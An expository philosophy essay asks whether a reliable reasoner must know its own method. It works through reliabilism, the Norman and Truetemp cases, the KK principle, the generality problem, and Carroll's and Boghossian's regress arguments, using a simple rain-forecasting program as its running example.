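# Whether a reliable reasoner must know its own method: reliabilism, formal learners and logical inductors

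## The question and the terms it needs

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and the justification of beliefs, philosophers have long disagreed about how much reasoners must know about their own reasoning. People reach true beliefs by sight, memory and inference, but few of them could describe how any of these works. Some philosophers hold that such a belief lacks something until the believer can see what supports it. Others hold that a good method of forming beliefs is enough, even if the believer knows nothing about the method. Statisticians and logicians have since added a new kind of test case, the formal learner, which is a mathematically defined procedure for forming beliefs from data or proofs. One can prove how accurate a formal learner becomes and what, if anything, it learns about itself.

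A very simple formal learner forecasts rain. Each evening it takes the number of days on record, *n*, and the number of those days that were wet, *r*, and prints (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2) as the probability of rain tomorrow. On the first evening, with no record, it prints 1/2. After ten days, three of them wet, it prints 4/12, or about 33 percent. After a thousand days, three hundred of them wet, it prints 301/1,002, or almost exactly 30 percent. The statistician Dawid used this rule as an example in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) and showed that its forecasts match the frequency of rain in the long run if that frequency settles to some value. The program stores only the two counts, *n* and *r*, and contains no description of itself.

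Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella may well say that nothing is missing from the program's reasoning, since its forecasts are as reliable as its record suggests. A critic will reply that the program has no reason for its forecast, cannot detect when its rule stops working, and succeeds because a programmer picked a rule that suits the climate. Both answers are plausible, partly because "self-knowledge" covers several things, and the program could have some of them without the others.

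### Processes, reliability and credence

A belief-forming process is any procedure that takes inputs such as data or proofs and returns beliefs or probabilities. *What Is Justified Belief?* (Goldman 1979) defines a process similarly, as something that maps input states to output states. Memory is one of Goldman's examples, since it can take in the belief that Lincoln was born in 1809 and return the same belief later. For Goldman a process is a general type, not a single event in someone's head, because only something that can recur can yield true beliefs 80 percent of the time. The rain rule fits the definition because it takes the weather record as input and returns a probability. Calling that probability a belief is a convention and does not imply that the program has an inner life.

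Reliability is the tendency of a process to give true beliefs or accurate probabilities over a stated range of situations. Goldman left it open whether "tendency" refers to how often a process actually succeeds or to how often it would succeed. Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, argued that only the second reading fits the ordinary use of the word, because an atlas that nobody opens may still be reliable. He also explained why the range matters. If I claim that my thermometer is reliable, the fact that it would give a wrong reading on the sun does not refute me, because I never meant to include the sun.

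The range for the rain rule is the set of climates in which the frequency of rain settles. In a climate where dry and wet spells alternate and each lasts ten times as long as the one before, the share of wet days never settles, and the forecasts swing forever between roughly 9 and 91 percent, lagging behind the weather. The code is the same in both kinds of climate, so a claim that the program is reliable is incomplete unless it names a range.

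A credence is a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1. In Alan Hajek's example, a credence of 1/2 that a coin will land heads corresponds to valuing a bet that pays $1 on heads at 50 cents. A single wet day cannot show that a credence of 0.3 in rain was mistaken, so we have to judge the accuracy of credences over many cases.

One measure of it is calibration, which means that in the long run a share *p* of the claims given probability *p* turn out true. If a calibrated forecaster announces a 30 percent chance of rain on a great many days, it will rain on about 30 percent of them. More exactly, for any probability *p* and any small margin, if the credence lies within that margin of *p* in infinitely many cases, the share of those cases that come true must end up within the same margin of *p*. Dawid argues that the rain rule passes this test because, if the frequency of rain settles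 at 30 percent, the forecasts do too. From some day onwards every forecast is then close to 30 percent, and the share of wet days among those forecasts is also 30 percent.

Dawid notes that some writers call calibration "reliability". The two terms should be kept separate, because calibration is a fairly undemanding kind of accuracy. Abram Demski illustrates this in *Reflective Bayesianism* with the endless sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, and so on. A forecaster who always gives the next digit a one-half chance of being 1 is calibrated on this sequence, although anyone who spots the pattern can forecast far better. A forecaster who always says one third is not calibrated.

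If 0 stands for a dry day and 1 for a wet one, the rain rule behaves like Demski's first forecaster. It soon gives rain a probability close to 50 percent, and half the days are wet. But no wet day ever follows another, and the program still gives rain about the same probability after each wet day. Dawid recommended a stricter test, which compares forecasts with outcomes only on days that follow a wet day. The program fails this test, although it passes when all days are counted.

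A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together guarantee the agent a loss. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) gives the case of someone with credence 0.5 that it will rain today and credence 0.6 that it will not. This person should be willing to pay $0.50 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains and $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if it does not. The two bets cost $1.10 together and exactly one of them returns $1, so the person loses $0.10 whether or not it rains.

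The bookmaker can do this without knowing anything about the weather, which is why philosophers take a Dutch book to expose a fault in the credences themselves. Credences without that fault can still be inaccurate. A resident of the Atacama desert who assigns credence 0.9 to rain and 0.1 to dry weather is safe from this particular Dutch book but badly wrong nearly every day.

### Four kinds of self-knowledge

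Knowledge of one's own beliefs means having accurate beliefs about what one currently believes and how strongly. The rain program lacks it, even though it prints its credences, because "30 percent" is a claim about tomorrow's weather rather than about the program. If the programmer adds a log of all forecasts, including the current one, and a routine that answers questions about them, the program can correctly tell a user how probable it considers rain. It still has no information about the sum that produced the number.

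People are often in a similar position. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology*, Descartes arguably thought that people could always discover the causes of their beliefs, but many scholars now think that reflection doesn't always reveal them. I may know that I distrust a neighbour without knowing what caused the distrust.

A reasoner goes a step further when it represents its method, which means that its beliefs include a description of the procedure that produces them. Suppose the programmer now installs a catalogue of forecasting rules in which entry 17 reads "add one to the number of wet days, add two to the number of days, and divide". The program can work out what entry 17 would forecast from any record, and could even hold credences about how well it would do in Denver. Entry 17 describes the rule behind the program's own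 rain forecasts, but the catalogue does not mark it as the program's own.

The program still lacks self-identification, which means knowing that a described procedure is one's own, not just that it exists. A patient might understand every detail of a case history in a medical journal without realising that it is about her. Once the program has the information that entry 17 describes its own procedure, it can go from "entry 17 gives 30 percent on this record" to "my forecast on this record is 30 percent". Without that information it cannot make the inference, even if the catalogue and the log both contain the figure.

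Endorsement, finally, is the belief that one's own method is reliable. A program could identify itself with entry 17 and have a low opinion of entry 17's reliability, or no opinion at all. Demski draws a related distinction between simple belief in a doctrine, which amounts to reasoning as the doctrine prescribes, and reflective belief, which involves accepting whatever would justify reasoning in that way. A sensible reasoner can know which credences are its own and still prefer those of another procedure. For example, if a task depends on the prime factors of large numbers and the reasoner does not know them, it can prefer the credences of a procedure that includes an accurate factoring program.

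Endorsement can be stronger or weaker. Demski counts believing that one is calibrated as a way of endorsing one's probabilities, though not a very strong one, and the example of the alternating weather shows how little that belief may guarantee.

These four do not form a series in which each requires the one before it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes chicken-sexers, people who reliably sort male from female chicks without knowing how they do it. A sorter who has seen the tally of her results can reasonably believe that her method works, even if she can identify it only as whatever she does when she looks at a chick. She therefore endorses a method she cannot describe. Endorsement can also be mistaken, as it is for most gamblers who trust a betting system, so it counts as self-knowledge only where the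 method is reliable.

With the log, the catalogue, the link to entry 17 and a high rating for entry 17 added, the rain program still prints (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so it is exactly as reliable about rain as before. I don't put much weight on this, because the example guarantees the result by construction. A critic can suspect that the programmer now understands the method in the program's place. Rain also does not depend on what anyone forecasts, whereas a reasoner with beliefs about its own future beliefs has a method that is part of what it is trying to predict.

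### Internalism and externalism

Philosophers have mostly treated this question as one about justification, which separates a well-founded belief from a lucky guess. Internalism is the view that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer through introspection or reflection. Externalism is the view that facts the believer can't access, such as the reliability of a process, can help justify a belief. David Armstrong brought the term "externalism" into the debate in 1973. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), he compared a belief that reliably indicates the truth to a thermometer that reliably indicates the temperature, which it does without any understanding of how it works.

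In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the dispute, Clayton Littlejohn states the disagreement in terms of duplicates. If two thinkers are alike in every internal respect, internalists conclude that the same beliefs are justified for both, and externalists deny that this follows. Suppose two copies of the rain program have identical stored data, including their records of a thousand days. One runs in a climate where the frequency of rain has settled for good, the other in a climate where wet and dry spells are about to start lengthening tenfold. An internalist must judge the two copies' forecasts equally justified, but an externalist who ties justification to reliability can judge them differently.

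Internalists require less self-knowledge than one might expect. Mentalists, such as Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, count a thinker's whole mental life as internal, including any parts that reflection does not reach. Accessibilists require access, but usually only to the reasons for a belief. The program would then need access to the record of three hundred wet days in a thousand, but not to the rule that turns the record into a number.

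The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises accessibilists to require access only to whether a person has good reasons, not to whether those reasons produced the belief, because the causes of beliefs are often hidden. Philosophers commonly cite Laurence BonJour for a stricter version that also requires access to whether the belief is justified, which comes close to requiring endorsement.

Externalism is compatible with self-knowledge. Goldman leaves open whether a person with a justified belief also knows that it is justified, but he does not make that knowledge a condition of justification.

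### Three questions

The issue came up again for logical inductors, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to sentences of logic and mathematics, including sentences about their own probabilities. A commenter on Demski's *Reflective Bayesianism* doubted that a logical inductor knows which program it is, but granted that logical inductors seem to carry out a virtuous epistemic process "whether or not they understand that". Demski uses "virtuous epistemic process" to mean a process of thinking whose next output the reasoner is willing to believe.

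That concession touches on three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. The first is whether reliability requires self-knowledge. For formal learners, this is a matter of proof. One process that is reliable over a stated range without any self-knowledge is enough to show that reliability over that range does not require it.

Is self-knowledge necessary for epistemic virtue, that is, for being a good reasoner and not merely an accurate one? Counting successes cannot settle this alone. Two people may agree about every forecast the rain program will ever make but disagree about what good reasoning is, and so about whether the program reasons well.

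Self-knowledge can be useful to a reasoner without being necessary. In the alternating climate, a rain program with a log could compare its past forecasts for days after rain with the outcomes. It would find many forecasts near 50 percent and no wet days, and could then lower its forecasts for such days. To do this, it would need accurate records of its own credences, but not entry 17.

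## Reliable processes that are unaware of their own reliability

Process reliabilism is the theory that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that caused the belief. If the theory is correct, a believer who, like the rain program, has a good rule but no information about it can have justified beliefs. Goldman reached the theory by comparing examples. Confused reasoning, wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation produce unjustified beliefs and often lead to error, while perception, memory, good reasoning and introspection produce justified beliefs that are mostly true. More reliable processes also seem to produce better justified beliefs. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far away, and is less likely to be mistaken.

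### Goldman's clauses

Goldman wanted to explain justification without presupposing it, so he barred terms such as "knows" and "has good grounds" from the base clause, on which the rest of his theory builds. Under this clause, a belief is justified if it results immediately from a reliable belief-independent process. Such a process, of which seeing is the usual example, takes no beliefs as inputs.

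Reasoning and memory need a separate clause because they work on earlier beliefs. Even good reasoning can't be expected to reach the truth from false premises, so Goldman requires only conditional reliability, which means that a sufficient proportion of the outputs are true when the inputs are true. Under this clause, a belief is justified if it results immediately from a belief-dependent process that is at least conditionally reliable and the beliefs on which the process operated are themselves justified. A closing clause adds that no belief is justified in any other way.

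Reliabilism's conditions for justification concern how a belief actually came about. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*, a woman sees a blue jay in her back yard, which gives her an excellent reason to believe that there is an animal there. But if she believes it only because a notorious liar told her so, her belief is not justified. Conversely, someone who has forgotten the compelling evidence they once had for a belief may be unable to defend it when asked. Goldman still counts the belief as justified, because good reasoning produced it and memory preserved it.

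He then found a case in which the two clauses give the wrong result. Jones has accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and later developed false memories of that period. Jones keeps believing his memories. Perception and memory are reliable enough, so his beliefs are justified under the clauses, but Goldman thinks they are not.

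Goldman's solution was to add a condition that the believer must have no other reliable or conditionally reliable process available that would have led him not to hold the belief if he had used it along with the process he actually used. Jones fails this condition because properly weighing his parents' testimony would have led him to suspend judgment. Goldman offered this wording tentatively and admitted that "available" is vague. He had in mind processes such as recalling evidence one already has and working out what it implies, and he did not want to require everyone to keep gathering new evidence.

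Goldman considered and rejected a simpler solution, endorsement, which would require Jones also to believe that his memory is reliable. Jones could stubbornly believe this despite what his parents told him, and his memory beliefs would be no better justified. Requiring the belief about reliability to be justified would make the definition of "justified" circular. Goldman also tried requiring that a reliable process produce the belief about reliability. That would deny justified beliefs to animals and young children, who have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from. It is also hard to see why the reliable origin of a second belief should justify the first if the first belief's own reliable origin cannot.

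So none of Goldman's clauses requires believers to describe their method, identify it as their own or endorse it. Evidence that the method is unreliable can still remove their justification, as it does for Jones, who has evidence that his memory is bad. But they do not need evidence that the method is reliable, so a child who has never thought about memory keeps her justification for what she remembers.

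### Norman and Truetemp

Laurence BonJour thought this asked too little of the believer. He led up to his best-known example with several easier ones, which Hauptli (2013) sets out in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*. Samantha, Casper and Maud each believe for no reason that they are clairvoyant, and each comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Samantha ignores evidence that he is somewhere else, Casper ignores his own repeated failures to confirm his power, and Maud ignores extensive evidence from her friends that no such power exists. A reliabilist can agree that none of the three is justified, since, like Jones, they neglect evidence they already have.

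BonJour's Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, but he has no evidence for or against the possibility of clairvoyance or his having it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York, though he has no evidence about where the President is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he has no vision of New York or anything else resembling perception, just the belief. BonJour judges that Norman is irrational and irresponsible to accept the belief, and therefore not justified.

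Keith Lehrer's example uses an implanted device instead of clairvoyance. During brain surgery, an experimental surgeon puts a tiny device called a "tempucomp" in Mr Truetemp's head. The device measures the temperature accurately and causes him to have matching thoughts about it. Truetemp does not know the device is there. He is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he never checks a thermometer. He now believes, correctly, that it is 104 degrees. *Belief Ownership without Authorship* points out that this case is harder to dismiss than Norman's because it does not rely on a scientifically disreputable faculty.

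Lehrer's conclusion is about knowledge, while BonJour's is about justification. Mattey (2002) writes in *Lehrer's Theory of Knowledge, Chapter 7, Externalism and the Truth Connection* that Lehrer distinguishes having correct information from knowing that it is correct. Truetemp has correct information, but he has no idea that his thoughts about the temperature are accurate.

BonJour's argument can be set out in five premises:

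1. A reliable process produced Norman's belief.
2. Norman has no evidence, and no further process available to him, that would have led him to give the belief up.
3. If process reliabilism is true, any belief that meets these two conditions is justified.
4. Norman's belief is irrational from his own standpoint, because as far as he can tell he has no means of knowing where the President is.
5. No belief that is irrational from the believer's own standpoint is justified.

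The first three premises imply that Norman's belief is justified if reliabilism is true. The last two imply that it is not justified, so reliabilism is false. A parallel argument, using Truetemp, is about knowledge instead of justification.

BonJour supports his view of Norman with a bet. Suppose that Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and that he must stake money on either this belief or his belief about the President. BonJour thinks it would be rational for him to choose the Attorney General. An onlooker who knew Norman's record could treat him like a thermometer and bet on the President, but Norman can't do this because he doesn't know his own record. The example is good evidence that self-knowledge helps people decide which of their beliefs to act on. It is weaker evidence about justification, since a reliabilist can reply that both of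 Norman's beliefs are justified and that he has no way of telling which is the safer bet.

### Replies to the two cases

Goldman's condition on available processes is a kind of no-defeater condition. A defeater is evidence that takes away the justification a belief would otherwise have. The condition explains why the beliefs of Samantha, Casper and Maud are unjustified, but it applies to Norman only if he has a defeater too, which premise 2 denies. Goldman later argued that Norman does have one. An ordinary adult can work out that if he were clairvoyant, he would have noticed signs of it, such as inexplicable beliefs that turned out to be true. Norman has noticed no such signs, so he has reason to think he lacks the power.

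This is convincing for Norman as most readers imagine him. BonJour could instead describe a Norman who is too young or too isolated to have any idea what a clairvoyant would notice, which would make premise 2 true. But this Norman would be like a small child who trusts her eyes, and it would no longer be obvious that he is irrational.

BonJour also objected to the condition directly, with the example of a historian named Cecil. Cecil answers a historical question correctly using reliable scholarly methods. He also owns a crystal ball that usually answers such questions correctly but would have been wrong this time. If he had consulted it, he might have dropped his true belief, so the condition seems to make a well-researched belief unjustified. Goldman's restriction to evidence the believer already has avoids this result, because looking into the ball would be gathering new evidence. But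 the condition then depends heavily on the vague word "available".

In 1992 Goldman proposed a different amendment, often called approved-list reliabilism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in two stages. People first form opinions about which processes are reliable in the actual world and build mental lists of approved and disapproved processes. They then judge a belief by checking its source against these lists. Many people disapprove of extrasensory perception, and clairvoyance resembles it, so they judge Norman's belief unjustified even after hearing that his power is reliable.

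As psychology, this explains why readers reject Norman's belief, but it doesn't show that they are right to do so. Some philosophers turn it into a theory of when such judgments are true, for instance when the process is on the speaker's approved list. They therefore deny premise 3, since a reliable process may be missing from the list. On their theory, the opinions about reliability that matter are those of the person judging Norman, and Norman himself still needs none.

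Jack Lyons denies premise 3 in another way. He argues that a belief not based on inference is justified only if it comes from a "primal system". Such a system develops through both learning and innate constraints, and its outputs do not result from a train of reasoning that the believer can introspect. Human vision qualifies, but a power that Norman acquired last week from radioactive waste would not, nor would a newly implanted tempucomp. Because the believer may know nothing about how a faculty developed, Lyons can agree with BonJour about Norman without requiring self-knowledge. Virtue epistemologists tend to object instead that the credit for Truetemp's accuracy belongs to the surgeon.

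Other reliabilists accept that Norman is justified, so they have to deny premise 4 or premise 5. BonJour supports these premises by arguing that people have a duty to reflect critically on their beliefs, and that such reflection rules out believing things to which, as far as one knows, one has no reliable access. Robert Fogelin, whom Hauptli quotes, objects that hardly anybody reflects in this way on the sense that tells us how our limbs are placed. Most people have never heard of that sense, and those who believe there are only five senses are committed to denying that it exists. Yet they can tell without looking that their legs are slightly apart, and Fogelin sees nothing irrational or irresponsible in that belief. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, likewise argues that BonJour relies on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility.

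Unlike Norman, the people in Fogelin's example have trusted their sense of posture all their lives, and a failure would soon have made them stumble. Beebe (2004) uses this difference to defend reliabilism in *Reliabilism, truetemp and new perceptual faculties*. Studies show that people normally acquire perceptual faculties through long and difficult adaptation, so a surgeon would have to do far more than implant a device under Truetemp's scalp. Beebe finds that once readers understand this, they no longer think Truetemp's beliefs would be unjustified. However, a long adaptation might also give Truetemp some evidence that his temperature thoughts are accurate, and an internalist could say that this evidence is what changed the readers' minds.

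Philosophers also disagree about how far they should trust their first reactions to these cases. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg (2008), in *The instability of philosophical intuitions*, reported that people were less willing to say that Truetemp knows the temperature if they had first read about a clear case of knowledge, and more willing if they had first read about a clear case of ignorance. *The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) describes three attempts to replicate this, one in Polish and two in English, none of which found an order effect. The claim that these judgments are unstable now looks doubtful, although stable judgments can still be wrong.

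### Level confusion

Norman certainly has no justification for believing that his belief about the President is justified. It is less clear whether he therefore lacks justification for the belief itself. Alston, in *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, argues that many philosophers confuse such questions. Being justified in believing something has different requirements from being justified in believing that one is justified, and Alston calls it a level confusion to assume that the first requires everything the second does.

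Alston's dog sees him getting out its chain and knows that a walk is coming. The dog has no concept of evidence, so it cannot believe that the chain is good evidence of a walk. An adult may rely on a newspaper for local news without asking whether the paper is reliable. Alston thinks that if it is, she learns what has happened in town. He compares this with food: cardboard will not nourish me, but it doesn't follow that I must know my dinner isn't cardboard for it to nourish me.

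Alston criticizes Lehrer for arguing that a person to whom something looks red cannot justifiably conclude that it is red without information that the conditions are normal. Alston agrees that the conditions must be suitable, but he holds that the person needs to know this only if she wants to be justified in claiming that her belief is justified.

The charge is less damaging to BonJour, because he offers a principle to connect the two levels, the duty to reflect critically on one's beliefs. Alston allows that the existence of unreflective justification needs careful consideration, so the distinction alone cannot refute someone who argues for a link, though it does show that the link needs an argument. *Alston’s “Epistemic Level Confusion” and Disguised Fideism* contends that rationalists who follow Alston here end up as fideists, people whose trust in reason rests on faith.

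### Knowing that one knows

The KK principle, in its simplest form, is the claim that whoever knows something knows that they know it. It is the best-known attempt to connect the levels in the case of knowledge. Dogs and infants seem to be easy counterexamples, so the philosopher Roderick Chisholm defended a more careful version, which Alston quotes: if a person considers whether she knows something, and does know it, then she knows that she knows it. Goldman rejects the principle.

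Timothy Williamson developed the most influential argument against the principle that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). Suppose that a man looks across a field at a tree that is 20 metres tall, and count heights in whole metres. He knows by looking that the tree is not 10 metres tall. But his eyesight needs a margin for error. If the tree is 11 metres tall, he does not know that it isn't 10, because from where he stands he cannot tell those two heights apart. The same holds for 12 and 11, for 13 and 12, and so on, and he knows this about his eyesight. Suppose also that he comes to know whatever he correctly deduces from things he knows.

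If the KK principle is true, then because she knows that the tree is not 10 metres tall, she also knows that she knows it. She knows too that if the tree were 11 metres tall, she would not know that it isn't 10. She can therefore deduce, and so come to know, that the tree is not 11 metres tall. Repeating this reasoning for 12 metres, 13 metres and so on, she knows after ten steps that it is not 20 metres tall. But it is 20 metres tall, and nobody can know something false. At least one assumption must be false, and Williamson rejects the KK principle.

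A simple model shows that the remaining assumptions are consistent. Suppose that the woman knows a claim about the height exactly when it is true at every height within one metre of the actual one. If the tree is 20 metres tall, she knows that it is not 18 metres tall, since that is true at 19, 20 and 21. To know that she knows this, she would have to know it at all three heights, but at 19 she would not, because 18 is within a metre of 19. So she knows it without knowing that she knows it. In this model, each further level of knowledge requires another metre of margin.

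The idea that knowledge needs a margin for error fits well with reliabilism. *Reliabilism and its Rivals* (Beddor 2026) describes a related condition called safety. A belief is safe if it is true in the most similar situations in which the person forms the same belief by the same method. If the tree is 19 metres tall and the woman believes that it isn't 18, her belief is unsafe, because she could easily have formed the same belief about an 18-metre tree and been wrong.

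A defender of the KK principle can reject another assumption instead. It does not help much to say that small risks might accumulate over ten deductions until the conclusion no longer counts as known. There must be a last height in the series that she knows the tree is not, and a single deduction from there would let her know that the tree is not the next height either, which is a contradiction. Denying that she knows how large her margin for error is seems more promising. But people can learn the limits of their eyesight by testing it, and Williamson needs only one person who has done so.

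The argument shows that even a careful, self-aware observer can know something without knowing that she knows it, but this does not establish that Norman knows where the President is. The woman lacks the higher-level knowledge only near the limit of what she can see, and she is well informed about how she judges heights, while Norman has no information about his method.

### The generality problem

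BonJour's argument also assumes a definite answer to which process produced Norman's belief. One can correctly describe the process as clairvoyance, which is completely reliable in Norman's case, or as accepting a thought that came to him from nowhere, which is a poor way of forming beliefs for nearly everyone. If the second description is the relevant one, premise 1 is false and Norman is no counterexample to reliabilism.

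The generality problem arises because reliability belongs to types of process, and the process that produces any particular belief belongs to many types at once. In Beddor's example, someone sees a dog through a window. The process is vision, but it is also vision of a dog, and vision of an animate creature in good light on a Tuesday afternoon. These types can have different success rates. A type so narrow that only one case ever occurs has an actual success rate of 100 percent if that one belief is true and zero if it is false.

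Goldman raised the problem himself and thought that people ordinarily use fairly broad types of process when they judge beliefs. He suggested that the relevant types might have to be content-neutral, meaning that they accept inputs with any content. That would exclude believing whatever the Pope asserts. If the Pope were infallible, this process would be perfectly reliable, but Goldman would not count the resulting beliefs as justified.

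Very broad process types also cause problems. Mattey reports John Pollock's point that human vision works properly only in the light of a yellow sun, and that yellow suns are relatively uncommon, so vision may be unreliable in the universe as a whole. A reliabilist can restrict the type to vision in normal lighting. But if we choose that restriction only because it gives the verdict we wanted, reliability no longer explains the verdict.

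Dutant and Olsson report in *Is there a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* that Beebe has proposed such a solution and that Goldman considers it an interesting candidate. Any statistical approach risks reducing reliability to truth. If we keep dividing a type of process for as long as the division changes the success rate, nothing prevents us from separating the cases in which the belief was true from those in which it was false. Every true belief would then come from a perfectly reliable process.

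The process seems easier to identify in a formal learner. Philosophers have to guess which features of Norman's brain matter, but anyone can read the rain program's rule. The code gives one procedure that covers every possible record, so we do not have to decide whether the real process is "forecasting", "forecasting by counting" or "forecasting by counting in March". Because the program's forecasts are probabilities, a measure such as calibration has to replace Goldman's ratio of true beliefs to false ones, but that measure can also be defined exactly.

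The rule does not determine which cases should count towards its score. Where wet and dry days strictly alternate, the program is calibrated over all days but badly wrong over the days that follow a wet day. A forecast made on a wet Tuesday for Wednesday belongs to both classes, so whether the process behind it is reliable depends on which class is used. This is the same difficulty as with the dog at the window, except that here only the class of inputs is uncertain.

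A mathematician can deal with part of this by stating the class in the theorem, as Dawid's result about the rain rule does. A stronger theorem could cover many classes together, such as every class of days that some simple program can pick out in advance. The days must be picked in advance because otherwise we could choose just the days that turned out wet, and any forecaster who was ever less than certain of rain on those days would fail the test.

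No such theorem establishes which class is right for judging Wednesday's forecast, or whether the theorem covers the local climate. The code does not contain this information either. The program can be reliable over a given class without it, but someone deciding whether to trust the forecast for Wednesday needs it.

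## Regress and circularity when a reasoner must vouch for its method

Suppose a critic says that the rain program's forecasts are unjustified until the program has a justified belief that its rule is reliable. The program would need a method for reaching that belief, and the critic could then ask for a justified belief that the second method is reliable, and so on without end. If the program used the rain rule to check the rain rule, it would be assuming what it was supposed to show. People face the same regress and circularity, even in the simplest steps of logic.

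### Achilles and the Tortoise

Lewis Carroll set out the regress in a comic dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise has Achilles write down two premises and a conclusion from Euclid, which run roughly as follows:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

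The Tortoise accepts A and B but not that Z must be true if they are, and he challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to accept the missing step, C: if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees once Achilles has written it down. Achilles now expects him to accept Z, because it follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise replies that this is another hypothetical, and that someone might fail to see that it is true. So Achilles adds D: if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts D, still does not accept Z, and has Achilles write down E. Some months later the notebook is nearly full, and by the Tortoise's count they have reached step one thousand and one, with several million to come.

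The Tortoise accepts every sentence he is offered, but he never moves from the premises to the conclusion. Each new sentence only describes that move. C is true and harmless as an extra premise, but the longer argument still needs the move. So at some point a reasoner must follow a rule without using it as a premise. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer "is learning to do something". Abeles and Moktefi (2017) write in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* that nobody replied to the piece in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

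The same is true of the rain program. Entry 17 in its catalogue describes the forecasting rule, much as C describes the step to Z. If the programmer deleted the code that adds and divides but left the catalogue, the program would still contain a correct description of its method but would print no forecasts. The programmer could write new code that reads entry 17 and carries it out, but the computer would then run that code without looking it up in a catalogue. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) give a similar account of people in *Inferential Transitions*. They hold that the core of inference is a transition between thoughts, guided by rules that belong to the architecture of the mind.

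Someone can follow a rule and also believe that it is a good one without starting the regress in Carroll's story. The regress starts only if they need that belief as a premise before they can draw the conclusion.

### The taking condition

Perhaps a reasoner must be aware that the premises support the conclusion, without this awareness being another premise. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, starts from an everyday example in which he wakes up and recalls that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet. The inference is quick and takes little attention, but it is conscious and it is something he does.

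Under Boghossian's taking condition, to infer is to take one's premises to support one's conclusion and to draw the conclusion because of that. The condition is meant to separate inference from cases in which one thought merely causes another. In *Metacognition of Inferential Transitions*, Shea retells Boghossian's example of a highly strung man who finds himself thinking that there is so much suffering in the world whenever he thinks he is having fun. The first thought produces the second, but the second does not seem to him to follow from the first.

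If "taking" means having a further belief, the Tortoise can ask how that belief leads to the conclusion. Boghossian answers that the belief is tacit. On his view, it stays in the background, as a goal does during a task, and the reasoner can state it if asked for a justification. Shea doubts that ordinary people could always do this, because many could not explain why they drew a conclusion from an "if … then" sentence without a course in logic. Boghossian later grants that quick inferences like the one about the streets do not seem to involve a separate state of taking.

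Wright (2012), replying to Boghossian, would drop the condition. He also points out that people infer from claims they only suppose, or even believe to be false, for instance when they look for an absurd consequence. They need not judge the conclusion to be true.

The taking condition has some intuitive support. It would be odd to say, "It rained last night, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think they are wet." Ulf Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014), compares this to Moore's paradox, the oddity of saying "It is raining, but I don't believe it is." He thinks the condition attracts people because it appears to explain why such inferences sound odd, and he argues that a theory of inference should explain this without assuming the condition.

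### Blind but blameless reasoning

An earlier argument of Boghossian's implies that taking, whatever it amounts to, cannot always be knowledge that one's inference is valid. The argument appears in *Blind Reasoning* (2003), his exchange with the philosopher Williamson. In his example, a concertgoer reads that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing at Carnegie Hall today. He sees from the calendar that it is the 20th and concludes that she is playing. Logicians call this pattern, from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", modus ponens. Boghossian asks what justifies the concertgoer's conclusion, given that his premises are justified.

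The simplest externalist answer is that the inference is valid, so it can never lead from truth to falsehood. But suppose someone goes straight from the premise that x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers, with n greater than 2, to the conclusion that xⁿ + yⁿ does not equal zⁿ. This step never fails, as Andrew Wiles showed by proving Fermat's last theorem. Boghossian thinks it would be absurd to say that someone who knows of no proof is justified in believing the conclusion. A reliabilist could reply that the person was jumping to a conclusion about numbers, a process that usually goes wrong, but this reply depends on solving the generality problem.

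The internalist answer is that the concertgoer must be able to know, by reflection alone, that his premises give him good reason for the conclusion. Boghossian argues that this requirement leads in a circle:

1. To be justified in concluding that Argerich is playing, the concertgoer must be able to know that his inference is valid.
2. Suppose he knows the general truth that every modus ponens inference is valid. To apply it, he must reason that if an inference has this form it is valid, that his inference has this form, and that it is therefore valid.
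3. This reasoning is itself modus ponens.
4. So he can meet the requirement only if he can already reason justifiably by modus ponens, which is the ability that the requirement was supposed to explain.

Boghossian argues that even if the reasoner had direct insight into the validity of this one inference, with no general truth to apply, he would need another inference to get from "this inference is valid" to "I am justified in drawing its conclusion". As Wright pointed out, an internalist can avoid this only by insisting that the insight justifies the conclusion directly, as seeing a blue sky justifies believing that it is blue. Boghossian finds the comparison implausible. He thinks the case is more like seeing dark clouds and believing that it will rain, which depends on an inference even if nobody mentions it.

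He concludes that some inferences must be able to justify beliefs even if the thinker does not and could not know anything about them. He calls such reasoning blind, after Wittgenstein's remark that he obeys a rule blindly. But he also blames Norman, the clairvoyant, for trusting a power Norman has no reason to believe in, so he needs to explain why the concertgoer is blameless. He proposes that nobody can have the concept "if" without being disposed to reason by modus ponens. We can't blame people for lacking a prior reason to accept modus ponens if, without that disposition, they could not have thought about the question.

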